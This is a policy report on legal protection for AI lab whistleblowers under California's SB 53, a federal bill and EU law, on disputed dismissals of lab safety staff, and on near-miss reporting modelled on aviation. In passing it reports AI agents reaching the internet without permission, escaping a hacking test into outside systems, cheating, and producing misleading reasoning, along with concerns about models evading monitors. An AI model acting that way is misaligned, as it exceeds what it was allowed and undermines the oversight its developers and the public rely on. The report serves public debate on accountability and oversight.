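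Wiener said he could not recall many details of the late changes. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a spokesperson said they came from discussions among the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. The changes came so late that a California Assembly committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on the bill.

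Trade secrets are a good reason to limit whom an employee may tell, and SB 53 already does that. A report to the Attorney General is exempt from the public-records law, whether it comes from a safety evaluator or a server engineer. Gandhi's worry about unfair reports is more serious, but the requirement of reasonable cause already screens out the weakest ones. LawAI mentions a better argument for protecting only some employees, which is that people whose job is to manage these risks can judge them better, so their reports are likely to be more useful to an office with few AI experts. That would justify reading their reports first, but it wouldn't justify letting a company fire other employees for reporting.

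### The federal bill

Congress has been considering a broader law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, since May 2025. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it as S. 1792 with three Democratic and two Republican colleagues. The House version is H.R. 3460. The act would protect all three people in the example because its "covered individuals" include current and former employees and independent contractors.

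The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes two things that people may report. One is an "AI security vulnerability," a security failure or lapse that could allow someone, including a foreign entity, to acquire emerging AI technology by theft or other means. The technology must be at or beyond the state of the art at the time. An employee could therefore warn that a lab's best model is easy to steal before anyone steals it. Under SB 53, by contrast, the company has to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

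An "AI violation" can be a violation of any federal law in connection with developing, deploying or using AI. It can also be a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill does not set a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. In both cases, the person reporting only needs to reasonably believe that the conduct qualifies.

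The bill protects reports to a wider range of recipients than SB 53 does. These include any regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, and any colleague whom the person reporting reasonably believes can deal with the problem. The bill also protects people who testify or help in an official investigation. Like SB 53, it does not mention the press or the public.

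#### Complaints and remedies

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, under the procedures that already cover airline employees. If the department has not made a final decision after 180 days, and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial. The bill gives employees years to go to court, but the airline rules give them only 90 days to file the initial complaint. An employee who relied on the longer period could miss the first deadline.

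The bill's remedies are more definite than California's. An employee who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay plus interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the employee into private arbitration first. SB 53 has no rule against arbitration agreements. But the bill does not provide for the quick temporary orders that California allows, so an employee could wait months without a salary.

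The bill also offers no financial reward for reporting. Rewards have worked well in fraud cases. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* reports that whistleblower tips accounted for about 70 percent of the money the US recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023. But these rewards are usually a share of the money the government recovers, and there may be none to share when a warning prevents a disaster.

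#### Where the bill stands

The bill has not become law. The Senate sent it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no action since. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress normally passes. But Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July over the war with Iran (CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026)). In mid-October, the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, still listed passing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act among its campaigns.

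### What critics want Congress to change

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch support the bill but asked Congress in August 2026 to close three gaps. First, the bill would stop a company from using a confidentiality agreement against someone who has spoken up, but would not stop the company from writing one. Employees who do not know that the agreement is unenforceable may stay silent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, already punishes companies for agreements that impede reports to it, even if no employee was silenced. One such case in the 2024 fiscal year ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 is closer to the SEC's approach than the federal bill is, because it forbids developers to enter into contracts that prevent protected disclosures, though only for covered employees.

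The second gap concerns outsiders who test a lab's models but aren't paid by it. In their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) describe a researcher at an independent testing organisation who discovers that a lab has reported its results selectively. The lab may pay neither the researcher nor the organisation. The bill defines a person's employer as someone who pays them, so it would not stop the lab from cutting off the researcher's access. The paper proposes covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This would have mattered to the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach, because they depended on OpenAI's invitation.

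The third gap is equity, the shares or similar rights that make up a large part of pay at the leading labs. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put Anthropic engineers' median total pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Employees often cannot sell this equity without the company's cooperation, so the company can threaten their equity as well as their jobs. In 2024, one OpenAI researcher risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. An award of double the lost pay does little to offset such a loss if a court decides that equity does not count as pay. Sayidali and colleagues want the law to state that taking equity away can be illegal retaliation.

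Visas create a similar pressure. Many lab employees can live in the United States only while their employer sponsors them, so losing a job can mean leaving the country. Gitau and colleagues want the government to let these employees stay and work while their complaints are pending.

#### The "appropriate response" problem

Their most important proposal is to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond", so that a person could report a danger regardless of how the company had handled it. No other federal whistleblower law contains this condition, and the bill does not define it. In the invented example, the lab could add one more monitor, call that an appropriate response and argue that the evaluator had nothing to report.

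The bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that a violation has occurred. That standard should apply to both the danger and the inadequate response, so Gitau and colleagues go too far when they write that an employee would have to establish both. But the standard would not help someone who discovers a danger and calls the government the same afternoon, because the company would not yet have had a chance to respond. If research is moving quickly, a warning could be most useful while the employee is still waiting for an inadequate response.

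They would also protect reports of violations of state AI laws. Without that change, an employee who tells a federal agency that a lab has violated SB 53 would have to rely on California law for protection, unless the same conduct also broke a federal law or involved a substantial danger.

Finally, they would protect people who go public if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. The protection would not cover classified information. They acknowledge that protecting direct disclosure to the public would be new in American law, and this proposal would probably face the strongest resistance from companies worried about secrets. The protection matters most when the government receives a warning and does nothing, which could easily happen while no agency has clear authority over the danger.

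### European protection and the AI Office's tool

The European Union already protects some public disclosures. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive allows a person to go public if they have reported to the authorities and the authorities have not taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. They can go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

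The Directive would cover the evaluator, the engineer and the contractor if they worked in an EU country. It also covers self-employed contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and people who help a whistleblower. Relatives who could face retaliation at work are protected too. LawAI considers this important for AI because spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in the industry. Once a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the law presumes retaliation and the employer must justify its action. In California, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the employer's action.

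The AI Act extended the Directive to cover violations of the Act from August 2, 2026. The AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, had opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected violations in any official EU language and answer the office's follow-up questions while remaining anonymous. During the tool's first eight months, people who used it to report only AI Act violations could not count on the Directive's protection. Koch and Ganz advised the office on the tool, which Gitau and colleagues describe as the world's first whistleblowing channel specifically for AI.

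The Directive still protects only reports of breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat a law's purpose. It gives strong protection to an evaluator in Dublin who reports that a company has hidden a serious incident involving a model on the European market. But if the model has never left the lab, the AI Act may not apply to it, and a warning that it is dangerous may not reveal any breach. SB 53's protection would be more useful to that evaluator because it covers reports of dangers that break no law, but it is part of California's labour law and covers only people whose employment contracts fall under that law.

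The AI Office can accept a report from an evaluator in San Francisco and question the company if it sells models in Europe, but the Directive does not govern how an American employer treats an employee in the United States. SB 53 does not clearly protect the evaluator either, because its list of recipients for protected reports does not include foreign regulators.

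## What happens when employees speak out

Employees who have publicly criticised the leading labs have mostly done so in the press, in open letters and on social media, where the law protects them least. Outsiders cannot count the employees who reported to California's Attorney General instead, because those reports are exempt from the public-records law. The table lists the main public cases.

| Who spoke | Channel | What outsiders learned | Cost to the employee |
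|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Refused to sign a silence agreement, then spoke publicly | OpenAI tied departing employees' equity to their silence | Risked nearly $2 million, until OpenAI backed down |
| 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2024 | Open letter | Staff felt unable to voice concerns, but gave few details | No known penalty for signing |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Resignation posted on X, then testimony | Colleagues privately feared a catastrophe | Equity that would have vested in two months |
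| Joe Benton, Anthropic, and Josh Engels, Google DeepMind, September 2026 | Public statements after leaving for an outside evaluator | Why they thought the labs needed outside checks | Gave up their jobs at the labs |
| Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI, October 2026 | Letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, posted on X | A dispute over contact with outside evaluators | OpenAI had already dismissed them, for disputed reasons |

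### The 2024 agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo, a researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage, and that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. OpenAI also said it would release former employees from their agreements, according to a Bloomberg story that FinGaz reprinted as *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

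Kokotajlo's case changed the company's behaviour quickly, partly because the complaint was easy to check. Once the news site Vox had published some of the written agreements, nobody had to rely on a former employee's account of what they contained.

The open letter that followed in June, which VentureBeat printed in full, was harder to act on. Its 13 signatories wanted companies to stop using agreements to suppress criticism about risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted companies to tolerate open criticism and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

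The letter described general dangers but no particular model or incident. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for accusing the company of recklessness without giving many details. The criticism was reasonable, though the signatories were protesting against confidentiality agreements. Readers learned that some insiders were worried but could not judge whether those worries were justified.

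Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed, credited the company with dropping the non-disparagement terms but warned that staff "may still fear other forms of retaliation". Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired that April, described one such form. In his account, relayed by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo about weak protection against espionage and shared it with the board after a major security incident, and human resources gave him an official warning for going to the board.

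OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. OpenAI said the security concerns had not led to his dismissal. In 2026, a similar dispute arose on a larger scale over whether a safety researcher had consulted outsiders or leaked to them.

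### The resignations of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote, "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and gave the end of the decade as the date. Coxon also accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

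Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the post drew more than 115 million views and that Coxon had left two months before his Anthropic equity vested.

The most informative response came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He replied publicly that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet. A senior employee who agrees under their own name while still working at the company is harder to dismiss as disgruntled than one who is leaving. Their statements are good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but they didn't describe a test result or an incident that a regulator could investigate, and sincere experts can be wrong about a risk.

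The resignation nevertheless had political effects. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited it with leading three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation. Other events contributed. The Hugging Face breach had already shown the public that a lab could lose control of its agents, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) lists the breach among Coxon's reasons for resigning. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, noted that the heads of AI companies added to public attention by calling for a slowdown themselves.

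Coxon took the warning to a New York City Council hearing on October 5 at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were sending representatives, three of them after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. A hearing, unlike a post on X, lets officials put a former employee's claims to the company and demand an answer. The council was also considering Menin's bill to give whistleblowers a share of any fines resulting from their reports.

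#### Moving to an outside evaluator

Benton and Engels left their labs in late August to work for METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Benton's main complaint in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) is that the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies". Benton thinks an AI company could lose control of its systems, or go through an explosive acceleration in research, without the public ever knowing. Benton also thinks people would be unlikely to support slowing AI development while they cannot see what they would be slowing.

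Engels had worked on Google DeepMind's safety team for artificial general intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reported his warning about the next five years. According to *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), a Chinese technology report from IT之家, Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He worried less about how severe any one recent incident was than about what the incidents together showed about the reliability of increasingly autonomous systems, the report said. At METR, he planned to study why models become misaligned and whether existing safeguards are adequate.

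An evaluator can combine an insider's knowledge with permission to publish, and a former lab employee knows which records to ask for. But METR sees a lab's internal records only if the lab agrees. In September, evaluators' access seemed to be growing. Anthropic had promised outside evaluators the same level of access to its models as its own employees, permanently, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "a great idea" on September 12. Less than three weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed its main technical contact for METR.

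### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had parted ways with three members of its safety staff, Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's inquiry. Wang was a program manager who, according to the researchers' letter, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown.

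OpenAI says that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it dismissed them after a thorough investigation. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

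The three gave their own account in a four-page letter on October 8. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) lists the letter's recipients as the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. The three denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required and denied telling the technology publication The Information about problems with monitoring Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. They asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, to honour its promise to bring evaluators inside the company, and to protect open discussion between its own safety researchers and outside ones.

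Each of them also described the reason OpenAI had given:

- Korbak said a manager told him that he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and he denies ever giving away the company's intellectual property.
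- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she said, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

OpenAI and Wang seem to agree that Wang opened an executive's email, but they disagree about whether it was an innocent mistake or a serious breach. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary Koch wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, includes Wang's statement that she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch's work is to help AI whistleblowers, and the commentary favors the researchers, but OpenAI could rebut this claim with a time-stamped record if it were false.

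Outsiders know much less about the other two dismissals, because OpenAI has not said what information Korbak and Balesni mishandled. A company may have good reasons not to publish such details, including the former employees' privacy and the secrets it says they exposed. Those reasons don't explain why OpenAI would refuse to give the details to Korbak and Balesni, if it did. Balesni has publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns. METR, which knows what it received from Korbak, declined to comment to NPR.

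Two days before the dismissals became public, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The timing looks bad for OpenAI but proves little. A company might dismiss the people who dealt with evaluators to escape outside scrutiny, or because it was about to give evaluators more access and had found that its staff were careless with secrets.

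#### Sharing with an evaluator or leaking

An outside inquiry depends on employees who decide, many times a day, what they may tell the investigators. When METR and Redwood's researchers found gaps in the data on the Hugging Face breach, someone inside OpenAI had to understand the request, find the missing records and judge whether it was safe to hand them over. No policy can anticipate every such decision. An employee trying to help will sometimes explain how a monitoring tool works, or mention an earlier incident that helps explain the current one, and the company may later consider either confidential.

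If the company can later reclassify such an answer as a leak, a prudent contact will share only what the evaluators specifically request. The evaluators will then miss whatever they did not know to ask about, and the company can still truthfully say it cooperated. The three researchers fear that OpenAI will limit evaluation more directly, by using their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing METR's access.

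OpenAI has an equally real interest in the boundary. An evaluator with access like an employee's will learn things that competitors and foreign governments would pay for, and a lab that cannot control what its staff pass on will invite fewer evaluators or show them less. Access therefore requires rules, and breaking them should have consequences, but staff must be able to understand the rules before they speak. A written agreement could list what the contact may share freely and what needs approval, and name someone who can decide doubtful cases the same day. A log of everything shared would let an honest contact prove what they had done and let the company identify someone who had gone too far.

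#### No known claim under SB 53

No retaliation claim under SB 53 has become public, from these three researchers or anyone else. An employee could complain to California's labour commissioner without announcing it, so there may be claims that are not public.

The three would face a difficult case. Balesni and Korbak probably count as covered employees because both worked on understanding or monitoring dangerous behaviour, and Wang might too. However, SB 53 does not protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so it would not protect Korbak if OpenAI dismissed him purely for what he told METR, even if he had been warning of a catastrophe.

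They would have a stronger claim if they had also warned a manager about a danger that met the act's high threshold, and OpenAI had dismissed them partly for that warning. The company's internal investigation would then be the main evidence, and the court could examine details the public has not seen.

An earlier dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish why someone was fired. In January 2026, the company fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that remaining employees will draw their own conclusions.

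### The companies' own channels

OpenAI responded to the "Right to Warn" letter by saying that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Senator Warren and Representative Trahan asked Altman for information about the company's whistleblower protections, citing a discrepancy between his public comments and reports of OpenAI's actions. In a letter, Senator Schatz's office noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself.

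In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in its AI Safety Index and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. The institute noted that OpenAI did so only after the press exposed its non-disparagement terms. SB 53 does not require developers to publish the policies for their mandatory internal channels or any figures on how those channels are used.

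Publishing a whistleblowing policy helps employees who are thinking about reporting a manager, because they may not want to ask the company for a copy. Outsiders can also check a published policy for gaps, such as whether it covers contractors or lets the accused person choose the investigator. Even a good policy doesn't show how the company applies it. To show that, the company would have to publish how many reports it received, how many it investigated, how long the investigations took, and how many of the people who reported later left.

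The October letter was an unusual public test of OpenAI's channels because it went to the kind of internal bodies the company had cited in 2024. The public replies came from the company's press account and an unnamed research leader. If the Safety and Security Committee examined the dismissals itself, it has not published its findings.

### Evidence from other industries

AI labs have had too few whistleblowing cases for anyone to measure how well their reporting channels work. Researchers know more about whistleblowing on corporate fraud, where employees face a similar choice between protecting their careers and raising a concern.

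*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers started from shareholder lawsuits, removed the weak ones and traced who had first brought each fraud to light. Among the cases exposed by someone other than the company's management, employees exposed 17 percent, though they had no duty to look for fraud. Auditors exposed 10 percent and the SEC, the financial regulator, 7 percent.

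In 82 percent of the cases where a named employee spoke out, the employee reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their responsibilities significantly changed. These are the employees' own accounts, and those who stayed anonymous may have fared better, but the figure helps explain why so few employees speak out.

Financial rewards seemed to make employees more likely to expose fraud. American law lets a private person sue a company that defrauds the government and keep part of what the government recovers. Such suits are common in health care because the government pays for so much of it. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in industries where these rewards were unavailable.

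The SEC has offered its own rewards since 2011. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. By September 2024, it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. A popular channel also requires a lot of sorting. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received almost 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It made awards to 47 people that year.

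Internal channels can be useful too. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analyzed more than a million reports that employees of American public companies had made through a commercial hotline provider. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 percent less paid in settlements. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. Still, an unused hotline at a lab is probably more cause for concern than a frequently used one.

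#### What carries over to AI

The personal risks carry over most directly, and they are probably greater at AI labs because anonymity is hard to keep there and equity makes up much of employees' pay.

Whistleblower rewards like the SEC's would work poorly at AI labs. Even if SB 53 paid whistleblowers the SEC's highest rate, 30% of the fine, the maximum fine of $1 million would yield $300,000, little more than half of an Anthropic engineer's median yearly pay. Menin's proposal for New York City would have the same weakness unless the fines were large.

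The biggest difference is that an investigator can check whether fraud took place. Fraud has a legal definition and leaves invoices, accounts and emails. An accountant who reports false sales can point to the entry, and someone who has never met the accountant can establish whether the sales took place. Coxon's judgement that the labs are gambling with people's lives cannot be settled this way, because two honest experts can read the same test results and disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to use.

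But many warnings about AI concern facts. In May, OpenAI staff saw agents using the internet without permission, and in June others let a hacking test continue after a security alert. Staff could have reported either fact to an official with a date, a log and the name of a system. An investigator could then have confirmed it without deciding how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The studies of fraud apply better to reports like these than to resignation letters. No named employee is publicly known to have made such a report before Hugging Face announced the breach. Anonymous sources, including those who told Axios about misleading reasoning in unreleased models, have revealed more about conditions inside the labs than named employees have.

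The evidence from fraud also has a limit that matters more for AI. Dyck, Morse and Zingales could study only frauds that came to light, usually after investors had lost money. Courts can return some of that money, but a warning that a model might escape control is valuable mainly before it escapes.

### The case against wide protection

Companies have good reasons to fear disclosures by well-meaning staff. An engineer who wants to prove that a model can evade its monitors may have to describe how, and the description could help an attacker or end up in the training data of later models. Someone who explains why a new training method makes reasoning harder to monitor also tells competitors about the method. The Information's article about Astra raised a concern that the public had an interest in hearing, but it was about a technique that OpenAI was trying to keep secret.

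Like the worry about trade secrets, this is a reason to limit whom employees may tell rather than which employees the law protects. The risk depends on how well the recipient guards secrets and whether the employee includes technical details the recipient does not need.

Mistaken alarms are also likely, because most employees see only part of a system and another team may know a harmless explanation for a frightening result. If an Anthropic employee had told the government about the weak evidence in the company's February risk report, which METR later criticised, the employee would have been right about the evidence but perhaps wrong about the danger.

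The harm from such mistakes depends on what a report triggers. If every report stopped a training run, a few confused or resentful employees could do great damage. A mistaken report does far less harm if it only leads an official to ask questions. Suppose six labs each had 5,000 employees, 2 percent of them made a report each year, and each report took an analyst two days to assess. The 600 reports would take 1,200 working days, the annual work of between five and six analysts. Cal OES and the Attorney General would have to hire people with rare skills but would not need a new agency.

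The loss of trust inside research teams is the hardest harm to measure. Safety work depends on people admitting that an experiment went wrong or that they do not understand a result. If they expect a colleague to pass such remarks to a regulator or a journalist, they may stop putting them in writing. Managers may then restrict access to worrying results, so fewer people can notice what the results mean. Investigators who later subpoena records would also have less written evidence.

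The three researchers attribute the same effect to their sudden dismissal and the rumours that followed, which they say made former colleagues afraid to speak in ways that had been normal at OpenAI a week earlier. Both fears are plausible, and a company can reduce both by telling its staff precisely which disclosures it forbids. OpenAI has told its staff that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, but while the reasons for these dismissals stay secret, employees who work with evaluators have to guess which conversations could get them dismissed.

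## Extending mandatory reports to near-misses

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to a NASA (2021) presentation, the crew told their company, but there was no mechanism for warning other airlines.

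A near-miss at an AI lab can stay inside the company. SB 53 requires companies to report an incident before anyone is hurt only if a model deceives its developer, and employees who speak up on their own take a personal risk. A law could require companies to report near-misses as well. Aviation and medicine have decades of good and bad experience with such reports.

### How aviation collects near-misses

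The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to hear about mistakes like the United crew's, but pilots had little reason to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run a reporting system, and agreed to pay for it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on April 15, 1976. The system's designers wanted it to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent, according to NASA's newsletter *CALLBACK*.

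Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs through another aircraft's altitude, but nobody is hurt. The pilot describes the error on a NASA form. Analysts who have worked as pilots or controllers read the report and may phone the pilot with questions. They then remove identifying details and return a dated slip that proves the pilot filed a report. The anonymous account goes into a database that anyone can search. If it describes a hazard that could affect other crews, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the people who can fix it.

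The FAA may still learn of the error in some other way and record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold, the last two of which appear in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

- The error was unintentional.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
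- The pilot can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

This gives a careful person who makes an honest mistake a strong reason to report it quickly.

By NASA's count, the system has collected more than two million reports. It receives about 100,000 a year, according to Wiles in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA uses them to find hazards, inform policy and study human error. Their effect on accidents is hard to measure, because flying has become safer for many other reasons since 1976. The reports also cannot show how common a mistake is, because pilots who report it more often may be making it more often or may just be more willing to admit it.

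Reading so many reports is a strain. In an older article by the news site InvestigateWest, the system's director said that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days, on a budget that had not grown since 1997. At today's volume, ten people would each have to read about 40 reports every working day.

### What hospitals miss

Reporting has worked much less well in American hospitals. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department, HHS OIG, found that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured only about 14 percent of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Staff did not consider another 61 percent of the events reportable. The remaining 25 percent were of kinds that staff commonly reported but had missed this time. Most of the unreported events therefore went unreported because staff did not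 recognise them as reportable, and a promise of immunity would not have changed that.

The inspector general could calculate these figures because reviewers had searched patients' medical records for harm instead of waiting for reports. A follow-up study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025), found 299 harmful events among 770 patients, and hospitals had missed 49 percent of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. This share isn't directly comparable with the much higher one from 2012, because the later study also counted harm as captured if hospitals found it by means other than reports, most often by reviewing records or monitoring patients in real time.

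Hospitals were no better at catching severe harm than temporary harm. They had investigated the causes of only 17 of the 48 captured events with enough information to judge (Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*). HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they also passed few captured events on to the authorities, although federal and state rules require them to report certain kinds.

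### What an AI system would need

A near-miss system for AI is more likely to work if it meets four conditions:

- Staff can tell quickly whether an event counts.
- Reporting an honest mistake is safer than hiding it.
- The recipient has enough experts to read the reports, and warns others who could make the same mistake.
- Someone independent searches the records for events that nobody reported.

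Protection for those who report will be the hardest part of aviation's system to copy, because there are so few AI developers. An anonymous account of a pilot's error over Denver could be about any of thousands of people, but anyone in the industry would know that an account of several hundred agents escaping from a hacking test was about OpenAI. An agency could combine several companies' reports, but that would remove the details another lab needs to avoid the same mistake. It is therefore more realistic for a law to limit what the government does with a report than to hide who sent it.

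Aviation's reporting system also protects the individual who made the mistake. AI laws require the company to report, so an engineer who accidentally left a test connected to the internet could still lose their job for admitting it. A company that wants to hear about such errors would have to offer its staff immunity like the FAA's.

Warning other labs about an incident can help them find incidents of their own. Anthropic did not discover that its models had entered three organisations' systems until the Hugging Face breach prompted it to search its logs. If OpenAI had told other labs in May that its agents were using the internet without permission, those labs might have searched their logs two months earlier.

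### Two proposals for a wider trigger

Arnold and Llerena of LawAI would require developers to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. That includes unexpected events, signs that a model has advanced skills in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Developers would have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Deception would be enough to require a report, but developers would no longer have to establish deception before a report was required.

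The Hugging Face breach would easily have qualified under a near-miss reporting rule. A model showing dangerous biological skill in a test or suddenly doubling the pace of a lab's research might also qualify, though neither event is an incident under SB 53.

A legislature should not simply copy this principle into a statute, though. An engineer who has watched AI agents cheat for months may not be surprised when they do it again, and cannot easily guess what would surprise an official. Similar judgements led hospital staff to miss most harm. Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency write and revise detailed rules. The agency could turn the principle into a list of recognisable events, such as an AI agent reaching the internet without permission, and remove an item once everyone understood it.

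They would also require only a short report for most events, and the narrow categories in today's laws would apply only to more burdensome disclosures. If writing a full report would distract engineers from containing an incident, the company could send a brief notice first. The full report could then explain how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the model had, and whether the company had seen anything similar before, none of which SB 53's four required items cover.

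OpenAI made a narrower proposal on August 21, 2026, and became the first major lab to ask for changes to SB 53. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for AI companies to be required to disclose hacks by their agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and testing, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. That could close SB 53's gap for models that misbehave before their training passes 10^26 operations.

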